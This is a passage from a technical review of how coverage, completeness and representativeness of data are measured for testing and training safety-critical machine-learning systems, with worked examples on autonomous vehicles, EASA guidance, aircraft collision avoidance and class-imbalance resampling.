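Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the comparison with milder faults, which they expected to favour coverage. For instance, they made the car ignore detections below 80% confidence instead of the normal 70%. Coverage still had no advantage over random testing. With one of the planted faults, the guided tests produced only 27 collisions, fewer than with no fault, which suggests that random variation was about as large as the effect being measured.

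Two studies of a drone in a simulated mine had clearer successes. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) combined five conditions with two values each, such as whether the mine is dark and whether a person is present, into 32 situations. They chose which faults to plant using prompt words from a standard method of hazard analysis. "Late", for example, led them to delay the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone then failed to slow down near a person. All three planted faults caused safety violations. SCALOFT had no random tests for comparison, so the result does not show that coverage caused its success. In one run in total darkness, the drone hit a bar, and a team required to cover darkness would have to try such a run.

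The later study, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), scored situations for risk using expert rules, such as that dark, narrow tunnels are dangerous, and tested only those that scored above 0.7. In ten runs of each of five faulty versions of the drone's software, these tests detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 12 of 50 for random tests. This supports concentrating on difficult situations, which differs from covering all of them because the method skips every situation it rates as safe. Proma does not report how often the unaltered software failed in the same tunnels, so some of the 48 failures might have happened without the planted faults.

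Coverage can fall as tests become more useful. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians who differed in how deliberately they chose when to step in front of a car. When there were few pedestrians, the more deliberate ones produced more of the close encounters that testers wanted, but situation coverage was lower because each test stopped at the first such encounter.

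So far there is little evidence that guiding tests by coverage alone finds more faults than random testing. The direct comparisons used simple cars with many faults, and Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature systems, whose remaining faults are harder to trigger. None of these experiments changed the training data, so they don't show whether a model learns better from data that cover more situations.

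### Labelling the situations in recorded data

A simulator records which situations it created, but somebody has to work out what each video of ordinary driving shows. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) developed a cheaper way to do this. They took 90,000 5-to-15-second scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles and labelled them for 68 types of conflict between road users, such as one vehicle turning across another's path.

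A mostly automated tool labelled 10,000 scenes, and Yildiz and colleagues treated those labels as correct. They used 8,000 of these scenes to adapt a large model that handles images and text, which then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a small model, SCOUT, to predict the large model's labels from numbers that the vehicle's perception software had already calculated.

They tested both models on the remaining 2,000 scenes and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real conflicts it detects. SCOUT scored 0.80 and the large model 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the large model 69.4 seconds and a human annotator 10 to 15 minutes. At those speeds, labelling all 90,000 scenes would take SCOUT about eight days on one graphics processor, the large model about 72 days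 and human annotators at least 15,000 hours.

The F1 scores measure agreement with the mostly automated tool, so they would not reflect the tool's mistakes. False detections are a particular problem for coverage because a few can make an empty box look full. Suppose a rare conflict occurs in 10 of the 90,000 scenes, and the labelling model detects all 10 but also wrongly reports the conflict in 0.1% of the others. The box will appear to hold about 100 scenes, of which about 90 are mistakes. Boxes that look thinly filled contain few scenes, so people can feasibly check them. Missed conflicts do less harm, since the team usually just films a situation it already had.

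### Sampling from the operational profile

Coverage does not show how often the system will fail, which is what a regulator or a passenger is most likely to ask. Estimating that requires test data that resemble real use. An operational profile describes this use by listing the kinds of input a system will receive and the probability of each. A profile for a road-sign reader might assign a probability of 60% to signs seen in dry daylight and 0.5% to signs seen in fog at night.

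A team can choose its test conditions at random with these probabilities, or it can skip the list and save images at random moments from cars on ordinary journeys. The second method has a great advantage over situation coverage because the sample can include conditions nobody listed.

The results then give a limit on the failure rate. Suppose the model fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and the team tests it on n independent inputs drawn from the profile. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

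(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n of its tests, statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Passing 3,000 tests without a failure gives a bound of 0.1%.

The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and to 6.3/n with two. A team that finds a failure will usually retrain the model, but it then needs a fresh sample to claim a bound of 0.1%. It cannot reuse the same 3,000 tests, because it now knows which inputs the new version has to pass.

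The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover only 100 seconds of one drive, and a model that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The number of different signs, or even of different drives, would be a more realistic value for n.

The profile also has to be accurate. Suppose a model misreads 5% of signs on rainy nights and 0.1% of all others. If rainy nights account for 1% of the signs a car passes, the model misreads about 0.15% of signs overall. If they account for 3%, it misreads about 0.25%. A car sold in a wetter country could therefore misread signs much more often than it did in testing.

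Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing. To show that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, a team needs 30,000 hours of representative operation without such a failure, or about three and a half years. To show fewer than one in a million hours, it needs about 340 years. The hours can be spread across a fleet or simulator runs, but Alexander and colleagues, citing earlier work on safety-critical software, say that testing alone cannot support claims of a rate below one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours.

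### Spending 3,000 tests in two ways

Suppose a sign reader passes 3,000 representative tests without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. One sign in 10,000 is a school-crossing patrol's stop sign. The chance that the sample contains no patrol sign at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

The team therefore has a 74% chance of never testing the model on a patrol sign. Misreading every patrol sign would add only 0.01 percentage points to the model's overall failure rate, so the bound of 0.1% can still be correct. But if cars using the model pass a total of ten million signs a day, they would misread about a thousand patrol signs daily, each with children nearby. The overall failure rate gives each of these errors the same weight as a misread parking sign.

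A larger sample helps, but slowly. The team would need about 30,000 images from ordinary driving for a 95% chance of including even one patrol sign. To show that the model misreads fewer than 10% of patrol signs, the team would need it to read about 30 of them without an error, and collecting that many would take about 300,000 images.

Now suppose the team divides its 3,000 tests equally among 60 situations, one of which is the patrol sign, and the model again passes them all. Each situation has 50 tests, so the upper bound on the failure rate for patrol signs is about 6%. That isn't very reassuring, but the first sample would probably have given no information about patrol signs.

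This leaves the team with weaker evidence about the common situations. If 90% of the signs a car passes belong to one situation, such as a clean sign in dry daylight, that situation has also had only 50 tests. Those tests cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 6% there, which would mean an overall rate of more than 5%. The representative sample, with the same total number of tests, ruled out any overall rate above 0.1%.

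To calculate an overall rate from tests of separate situations, the team has to weight each one by how often it occurs:

overall failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p₆₀f₆₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first situation in real use, f₁ is the failure rate in that situation, and so on. The coverage tests estimate the failure rates, but the probabilities can come only from an operational profile.

Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, combine the two kinds of information for a warehouse vehicle. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a person is present, give 16 situations. They use tests to estimate how likely each situation is to change into another or end in a failure. In their example, the chance of failure at each step is 1% when nothing is nearby and 7% when a person is. They then calculate the risk from any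 starting situation. But they exclude situations that did not occur during testing, and they acknowledge that this may leave out rare and dangerous ones.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can define coverage criteria for self-driving cars that are both simple and relevant. It also argues that there are too many possible scenarios for random testing to provide sufficient evidence, however many miles a manufacturer simulates.

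### Different choices for training and verification

Alexander and colleagues accept that a random generator based on real-use probabilities will mostly miss only very improbable situations, but they argue that the estimated probabilities will be at least slightly wrong, so some supposedly rare situations will be more common than estimated. A team that wants to ignore anything less likely than one in a million might therefore have to set its cutoff at an estimated one in 100 million. Supporters of representative sampling can accept this, because the 3/n rule shows how little 3,000 tests reveal about such situations. But supporters of coverage have to accept that a full grid gives no overall failure rate and covers only the conditions somebody listed.

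The argument for coverage is stronger for training data, because nobody needs to estimate a failure rate from the training set and a model trained without patrol signs has little chance of recognising one. Putting equal numbers of images in every box may still be a mistake. If one training image in 60 shows a patrol sign, the model may report patrol signs far too often on roads where they make up only one sign in 10,000. A reasonable compromise is to start with ordinary driving and add images of each rare situation until the model performs well on examples of it kept out of training.

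For verification, a team can keep two data sets. It draws one from ordinary driving to estimate the failure rate. It fills the other with rare and difficult situations, much as Paterson and colleagues recommend for verification data, to look for faults. The team has to keep the results separate. Suppose a model makes 3 errors on 3,000 ordinary images and 60 on 600 difficult ones. Its error rates are 0.1% and 10%. Pooling the images gives 63 errors in 3,600, or 1.75%, which depends mainly on how many difficult images the team included.

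## Can completeness against the operational domain be measured?

A team that collects rare and difficult situations for verification still has to convince an assessor that it has not missed any that matter. The York survey listed measuring completeness as an unsolved problem in both 2019 and 2021. Some of the most detailed attempts since then come from aviation, where the European regulator has told developers that it expects evidence of completeness.

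Completeness here means that every required combination of operating conditions occurs in the data, which is narrower than the York property Complete. Data can be complete in this sense without being representative, and vice versa, because representativeness means that the frequencies of conditions in the data match those in a stated target distribution.

### What the European regulator asks for

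The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. It lists objectives and, for many of them, "anticipated means of compliance", meaning ways an applicant could probably meet them.

Objective DM-07 requires applicants to verify their data throughout the data-management process. To check completeness, the paper suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, such as altitude. The applicant divides each dimension as finely as its parameter requires and counts the data points in each box. To check representativeness, the applicant verifies that the data are an independent sample from the right distribution, for example with a chi-squared test.

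At the end of the process, under objective DM-08, the applicant confirms, among other things, that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". A related objective, LM-16, is to evaluate the model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

The paper does not say what level is necessary, how finely to divide each parameter, how many points a box needs or how closely the data must match the target distribution. EASA, citing the European research project MLEAP, says that applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. One major difficulty is getting reliable information about how often things happen in the ODD. This caution is reasonable, but it means that one applicant could divide altitude into ten bands and another into a hundred, and both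 could claim full coverage.

The concept paper is not a regulation. EASA described the first issue as an early view of what it might expect from applicants. But the papers already have some practical force, because EASA applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product that the general rules do not cover.

EASA is preparing formal rules. In November 2025, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on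 AI in aviation*, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human may be present.

The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. A public consultation on the draft ran until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG 114* gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information, so detailed help with applying the standard may come after the standard.

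### Ways to measure coverage

The simplest way to measure completeness is to divide each parameter's range into bins and calculate the share of bins that contain data. But every bin can contain data while a combination is missing, as happened in the inherited set of 400 road-sign images. With ten bins for light and ten for distance, data from just 10 of the 100 combinations can be enough to cover all 20 bins.

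Counting combinations of bins would expose that gap, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes ForMuLA, a 2023 report by the agency and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, as the closest thing to such a check on the regulatory side. ForMuLA proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples, but demonstrates this only on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment. It relies on visual inspection of the result and does not specify how small the subspaces should be.

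Other measures are geometric. One is the share of the domain that lies inside the convex hull of the samples. This doesn't reflect how densely the samples fill the hull, so four images at the corners of the light-and-distance square would give 100% coverage even with none in the middle.

Another method draws a sphere around each sample and measures how much of the domain the spheres cover. The result depends on the radius. For images of signs at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres in a domain of 0 to 100 metres, a radius of 10 metres gives 100% coverage and a radius of 5 metres gives 50%. If the analyst adds up the full spheres and ignores overlaps, a radius of 20 metres gives 200%. According to Stefani and colleagues' summary, Hirschle and colleagues (2024) found that a sphere-based measure could exceed 100%.

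Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps together. It works better with many dimensions and shows where data are thin, but a wide bump can hide a gap. Suppose half the images show signs at 30 metres and half at 70. If each bump is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, the estimated density is highest at 50 metres, where there are no images. With a standard deviation of 5 metres, the density at 50 metres is less than a thousandth of the peak density.

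Statisticians can also model which combinations are likely, for example with copulas, which describe how parameters vary together. Stefani and colleagues point out that this does not directly help if the rule requires every combination to occur, however unlikely. A regulator would first have to agree that applicants may leave out the least likely combinations.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

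Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried the combination measure on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They treated its five inputs as the ODD and divided each into bins. The altitude bins are 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

| Input | Range | Bins in full grid | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
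| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. The researchers used a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. They also used a single bin for the previous advice, because it is included to stop the system from changing its advice every second and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

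They then removed cells using two rules about motion. The first is a limit on altitude. A conflict requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet of each other vertically at closest approach. The other aircraft flies level, and one's own can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. In τ seconds it can therefore close a gap of at most 53.3τ feet, so a conflict is possible only if the present gap is no larger than 100 + 53.3τ. The grid stops at 1,500 feet, which gives the limit

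h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

Ten seconds before closest approach, for example, any aircraft more than 633 feet above or below is too far away to matter. At about 26 seconds before closest approach, the limit reaches 1,500 feet, so at that point and earlier the whole altitude range is relevant.

The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when one's own aircraft is below the other and descending. Together, the rules reduced the number of cells by 60.2%, to 76,416.

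A rough calculation shows that the diverging rule removed most of the excluded cells. Half of all combinations of relative altitude and vertical rate are diverging, so removing them leaves 96,000 cells. Averaged over the 60 seconds, the altitude limit keeps about 79.6% of the altitude range, which reduces the count to about 76,400, very close to the published figure.

The diverging rule is also the harder one to justify. Suppose one's own aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending at 200 feet a minute, with 30 seconds to go. The rule removes this cell because the gap is growing. But the altitude limit allows for a climb at 3,200 feet a minute, which would close 200 feet in less than four seconds. If the system wrongly advised a climb here, it could cause a collision. Stefani and colleagues say their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, which seems too strong a claim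 for this rule.

The largest reduction came from fixing two inputs, which divided the grid by 288, whereas the motion rules divided it by about 2.5. Fixing the inputs was a choice of scope, not a result of physics, and the study does not prove that the system behaves equally well when the other aircraft is climbing or the previous advice was different. The choice also affects the altitude limit, because if both aircraft could climb or descend at full speed, the gap could close twice as fast and the whole altitude range would have to be included from about 13 seconds. This is acceptable in a demonstration of a method, which is how Stefani and colleagues present the study, but a safety argument based on this grid would apply only to encounters with aircraft in level flight.

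### What a covered cell shows

The researchers counted a cell as covered if at least one recorded state fell inside it. Their 1.97 million rows of data came from earlier simulations that were not designed to fill the grid. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.62%).

Coverage fell after the reduction because the motion rules removed about 69% of the covered cells. This may simply mean that collision avoidance was working, since an aircraft that has moved out of the way is usually diverging from the other.

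The list of 74,415 uncovered cells is more useful than the percentage, because engineers can turn it into new scenarios. Running more of the old simulations would probably help little. The 6,455 covered cells already have an average of up to 305 rows each, so the simulations kept repeating the same conditions.

A covered cell shows only that somebody tried those conditions. The cell would still count as covered if the system advised a descent when it should have advised a climb. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by the software researcher Jeffrey Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, disturbs the program's internal state and carries that disturbance to a visible output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition. Testing one state per cell also gives little evidence about the rest of the cell, which spans 30 feet of altitude, one second of time and 200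 feet a minute of vertical rate.

### Measuring representativeness

A second study considered how often each condition occurs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared data from the vertical system and a similar horizontal one with a target distribution for each input. They first tried the chi-squared test, which the concept paper mentions and ForMuLA had used. The test divides an input into bins and calculates

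χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

A large χ² means that data drawn from the target distribution would rarely differ from it this much. But for a given difference in proportions, χ² grows with the number of samples. Suppose the target is half day and half night, and the data are 50.2% day and 49.8% night. With 1,000 samples, χ² is 0.016, far below the usual cutoff of 3.84. With 1.97 million samples, χ² is 31.5, so the test rejects the data even though hardly anyone would care about such a small difference.

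This happened with the time to closest approach. Its distribution was almost perfectly even because each simulation counted down at a steady rate, yet the test rejected it however many bins the researchers used. The test also assumes independent samples, but many of the 1.97 million rows record successive moments of the same encounter. ForMuLA had reported a related problem on a smaller scale, in which its test could reject data that matched the target when plotted.

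The researchers therefore used two measures of the size of the difference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of cases that the target puts in bin x, and Q(x) is the share of the data in that bin. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same. If the target is 50% day, 30% dusk and 20% night, and the data are 60% day, 30% dusk and 10% night, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.05.

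If the data had no night images, the last term would be infinite. To avoid this, the researchers gave each empty bin a share of one in a million. With 70% day, 30% dusk and no night, the divergence is then about 2.3. A share of one in a thousand would make it about 0.9, so the result for data with empty bins depends partly on an arbitrary number.

The other measure, Cramér's V, removes the effect of sample size from the chi-squared statistic. For comparing data with a target, Stefani and colleagues define it as

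V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of samples. V is about 0.26 for the data with 10% night images and 0.53 for the data with none. An empty bin raises V much less dramatically than it raises the divergence.

| Input | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical system: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical system: own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
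| Vertical system: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: distance to other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Horizontal system: bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Horizontal system: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

Relative altitude shows that data can fill most bins and still match the target distribution poorly. The data reached almost 90% of the bins, but most of the recorded altitudes were within 500 feet of zero, while the target was a broad normal distribution extending 2,800 feet either side of zero. The data therefore contained far fewer encounters at 500 to 2,000 feet than the target, and this shortfall accounts for most of the divergence. Stefani and colleagues attribute the better score on Cramér's V to that measure's lower sensitivity to empty bins.

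That explanation may be incomplete, because the published values of V do not seem to follow from the formula. When data are close to their target, the KL divergence should be about half the square of V. For the distance to the other aircraft, half the square of V is 0.0002, but the published divergence is about 100 times larger. Elsewhere, the researchers describe a calculation of V that also divides by the degrees of freedom, which is 99 for 100 bins, and this would account for the difference. Without the extra division, relative altitude would score about 1.7, far above the 0.4 that counts as a "fail" on their scale. The two measures may therefore disagree about altitude only because of how the researchers scaled V.

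The researchers also set the targets and pass marks themselves. They had no suitable records of real flights, so they used expert knowledge to choose normal or uniform distributions as targets. They took the bands for V from a statistician's conventions for small and large effects, and proposed 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 as the boundaries for the KL divergence. They stress that none of these are regulatory limits. They accept that relative altitude may have failed partly because the target was wrong, since real encounters tend to occur at small differences in altitude.

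Under their final rule, every bin must contain data before the divergence is checked, so relative altitude fails at the first step anyway. The team then checks combinations of inputs. But filling rare combinations changes how often each condition occurs in the data, which can undo the match with the target. As with situation coverage and operational profiles, it is hard for one data set both to cover rare combinations and to match the target, although DM-08 calls for both in the test data.

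### Why the measurement is difficult

Each added condition multiplies the number of cells. With the bins from the second study, the horizontal system has four inputs with 100 bins each and one with 20, which makes 2 billion cells. Even if each of the 1.97 million rows fell into a different cell, they would fill only 0.1% of the cells.

One response is to group related conditions. Stefani and colleagues suggest merging the type and intensity of precipitation into a single parameter. This can hide a real difference, because heavy snow might blind a camera that works in heavy rain. They therefore recommend temporarily splitting the group again to see whether new failures appear.

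Another reply is to require coverage only of pairs, as LM-16 does. The horizontal system has 68,000 pairs of bins, far more manageable than 2 billion combinations. But collisions can depend on three inputs at once. An aircraft that is 800 feet below another and climbing at 2,400 feet a minute will reach the other's altitude in 20 seconds. Like the nine runs for the road-sign reader, a test set could cover every pair of these three values without including the collision course that combines them all.

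Bin size affects every result. If Stefani and colleagues had halved all three bin sizes in the vertical study, each cell would have been split into eight, and the same data would have covered between 0.33% and 2.62% of the grid, depending on how the states were spread within each cell. Larger bins would usually have raised the figure. Stefani and colleagues propose smaller bins where a parameter matters more for safety, but they used equal bins in the demonstration. A team could also test its choice by splitting some cells and checking whether the model's error rate differs between the parts, which would mean the cells were too large.

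A grid also can't measure coverage of conditions that nobody listed. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, found a partial way to detect them. They described nine basic driving situations, such as approaching an intersection, and searched for them in recordings from Boston and Singapore. About 2% of the Boston scenes (1,618 of 72,480) and 3% of the Singapore scenes (5,457 of 179,144) matched none of the nine. In one of these, the car seemed to be in a car park. Counting unmatched scenes shows how much of the recorded driving the list fails to describe, but it misses anything unusual in a scene that does match, such as a fallen tree across a straight road.

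Completeness is even harder to measure for images because they have no natural list of parameters. Brightness is easy to measure, but EASA says it is impossible to codify every possible background. The concept paper mentions principal component analysis, which compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that people can look for gaps in a plot, but compression can also hide gaps. For example, points on the surface of a hollow ball look like a filled disc when projected onto a flat plane.

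The concept paper also describes a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended domain. Nobody needs to label the data, but the team has to choose examples from outside the domain. A discriminator that rejects aerial photographs might still accept street scenes with foreign road signs.

A team could also measure coverage in the features that the network has learned. This would account for differences that affect the network's output but are missing from the grid. Stefani and colleagues regard this as a complement to their method, because a network may assign similar features to very different inputs, or very different features to similar inputs. Retraining also changes the features, so the team would then have to measure coverage again.

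### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Completeness is even harder to define for the adversarial domain, the inputs that a model may receive under attack. If an attacker can lighten or darken each pixel of a 256-by-256 greyscale image by one step, or leave it unchanged, there are 3^65,536 possible versions of the image. That number has more than 31,000 digits, and most people could not tell any of the versions from the original.

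A high percentage of completeness would mean little for a system under attack, even if a team could calculate it. A gap that covers 0.01% of inputs might cause trouble once in 10,000 cases in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for that gap and use it every time. An operational profile does not help either, because attackers change their methods when a defence blocks the old ones.

The concept paper takes a more limited approach. Under Objective LM-13, applicants should test robustness with, among other things, adversarial cases that do not come from the requirements but might affect the system's behaviour. The paper suggests using formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, to search for these cases, which developers could then add to the training data. Formal methods can sometimes prove that the model gives the same answer for every version of a particular image changed by up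 to a certain amount. But EASA notes that in current research such methods seem limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof about one image of a stop sign does not apply to another image, or to the sign with an attacker's sticker on it.

A team can still report which kinds of attack it tried, at what strengths, and the share of its test images for which a proof succeeded. These results measure only how thoroughly the team tested against known attacks.

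### Does higher coverage mean fewer failures?

All this effort is worthwhile only if coverage has something to do with how well a system works. The experiments with simulated vehicles at York gave little sign that coverage alone helps testers find faults. Braat and colleagues provide some evidence about training data. They trained a model to plan a car's path on the Singapore recordings and tested it on those from Boston. For each Boston scene, they calculated

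competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage is the number of training scenes with the same combination of situations divided by the number considered sufficient, capped at 1. Complexity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as obstacles and nearby traffic.

The planner made slightly smaller errors where competence was higher. The correlations with four measures of error were between −0.09 and −0.10, so competence explained only about 1% of the variation in error. But the share of paths that ended more than two metres from the right place rose as competence went from low to medium. Braat and colleagues suggest that a planner can get an unfamiliar scene right, for instance by staying still behind a stopped vehicle, and that their nine situations leave out things that affect performance.

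The result also does not show the effect of coverage alone, because the score combines coverage with complexity. Common scenes may be easier for reasons unrelated to the number of training examples. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary coverage themselves.

The vertical collision-avoidance system would suit such an experiment because simulated encounters are easy to generate. Researchers could build several training sets of 764,160 states each. One would have ten states in each of the 76,416 cells, and the others would leave out a quarter, half or three-quarters of the cells and spread their states over the rest. Because the sets are the same size, any difference in performance would come from coverage, not the amount of data. Some sets should leave out scattered cells and others whole regions, since a network may easily fill in a single missing cell but not a missing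 range of altitudes. The researchers would train the same type of network on each set several times and count conflicts in new encounters drawn from records of real flights.

If conflicts became rarer as coverage rose, coverage would have predicted safety for this system, and the results would show how much of the grid a team needs to fill. If networks trained on half the cells did just as well, the grid would be finer than necessary, or would divide the inputs in ways that do not affect the network's performance.

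DM-08 concerns test data, which needs a different experiment. Researchers could take 20 networks whose conflict rates they know from millions of simulated encounters. They could then run each network on small test sets of equal size, some with high coverage and some drawn at random from the flight records. Coverage would be worth requiring if researchers could identify the networks with the most conflicts better from the high-coverage sets than from the random ones.

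## Should class imbalance be corrected in the data?

Filling every cell of a grid equally makes rare conditions common in the data. Developers often do the same with classes, making a class that is rare in use, such as scans with a tumour, half of the training set. Researchers disagree about whether this helps, partly because they judge models by different measures.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. A model that called every scan healthy would be 99% accurate but useless. Training can produce something close to that model, because most learning algorithms reduce the average error over all the samples, and 99% of the samples are healthy scans. Neural networks usually learn from small batches, and if each batch has 32 scans drawn at random, nearly three-quarters of the batches contain no tumour.

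In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated patients, 1% of whom had the outcome being predicted. They trained logistic regression models, which are standard statistical models that output a probability, and labelled a patient high-risk if the probability was above 50%. The median model found none of the patients with the outcome. Average error also gives all mistakes equal weight, although a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary re-examination.

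### Copying, discarding and inventing samples

Resampling changes the class proportions before training. Random undersampling would keep 100 of the hospital's 9,900 healthy scans and discard the rest. Random oversampling would copy tumour scans at random until there were 9,900 of them, so each would appear about 99 times.

Undersampling wastes data. In one of the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, it left an average of 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge. Oversampling keeps all the data but adds no information, and a flexible model may memorise the copied scans.

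The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE), first published in 2002, avoids exact copies by inventing samples between existing ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, take a minority sample x, find its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and choose one of them, x′, at random. They then draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and calculate

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x)

The example in the SMOTE paper has x = (6, 4) and x′ = (4, 3), so the difference is (−2, −1). If λ is 0.3, the new sample is (6 − 0.6, 4 − 0.3) = (5.4, 3.7), which lies on the line between the two originals. The paper's pseudo-code, unlike its description, draws a separate λ for each feature. With 0.3 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, the new sample would be (5.4, 3.2), which is off the line. Two SMOTE implementations can therefore produce different data, depending on whether they follow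 the description or the pseudo-code.

Chawla and colleagues reasoned that a decision tree trained on copies draws a tight boundary around each copied point, while one trained on synthetic points tends to include the space between them. They tested this on 11,183 samples from mammograms, of which 260 showed calcifications. With heavy oversampling, the trees trained on copies were much larger than those trained on SMOTE's synthetic samples and recognised fewer calcifications.

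SMOTE assumes that any point between two minority samples also belongs to the minority class, which is often false. Blending two photographs produces a double exposure, and interpolating between a woman with two pregnancies and one with three can produce a record with 2.4 pregnancies. Small disjuncts also cause trouble. In a cluster of only four school-crossing patrol signs, each sign has just three neighbours of its own kind, so SMOTE would sometimes pick a neighbour from outside the cluster and create a sign partway between a round patrol sign and an octagon.

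### How resampling changes the probabilities

The main objection to resampling is that a model learns how common each class is (the base rate) from its training data. If resampling makes half the training scans show tumours, the model's probabilities will suit a hospital where half the patients have tumours.

Bayes' rule shows the size of the error. Let π be the share of positive cases in real use and s their share in the training set. For a given scan, let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a scan occurs among patients with tumours than among those without. The odds that this patient has a tumour are L × π/(1 − π) in real use, but L × s/(1 − s) in the training set. A model trained on the resampled data learns the training odds. If its output is q and the true probability is p, dividing one expression by the other removes L:

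p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)]

If tumours have a true prevalence of 1% but make up 50% of the training data, the correction divides the model's odds by 99. An output of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 1/99, a probability of 1%. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 9/99, a probability of about 8.3%. The corrected probability of a tumour reaches 50% only when the model outputs 0.99.

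The correction assumes that only the class proportions have changed, with the same kind of scans in each class as before. Random copying and discarding satisfy this on average. SMOTE does not quite satisfy it, because its invented samples are a new kind of tumour scan. Adding tumour scans from a specialist hospital with sicker patients would also break it. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, describe a plug-in correction for models trained on balanced data.

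The team also needs to know the prevalence, π, which an operational profile would supply. If π is 5% instead of 1%, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 32% instead of 8.3%. The patrol signs make up one training image in 60 but one sign in 10,000 on the road, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%, and an output of 0.99 to about 37%.

### Checking the correction against real models

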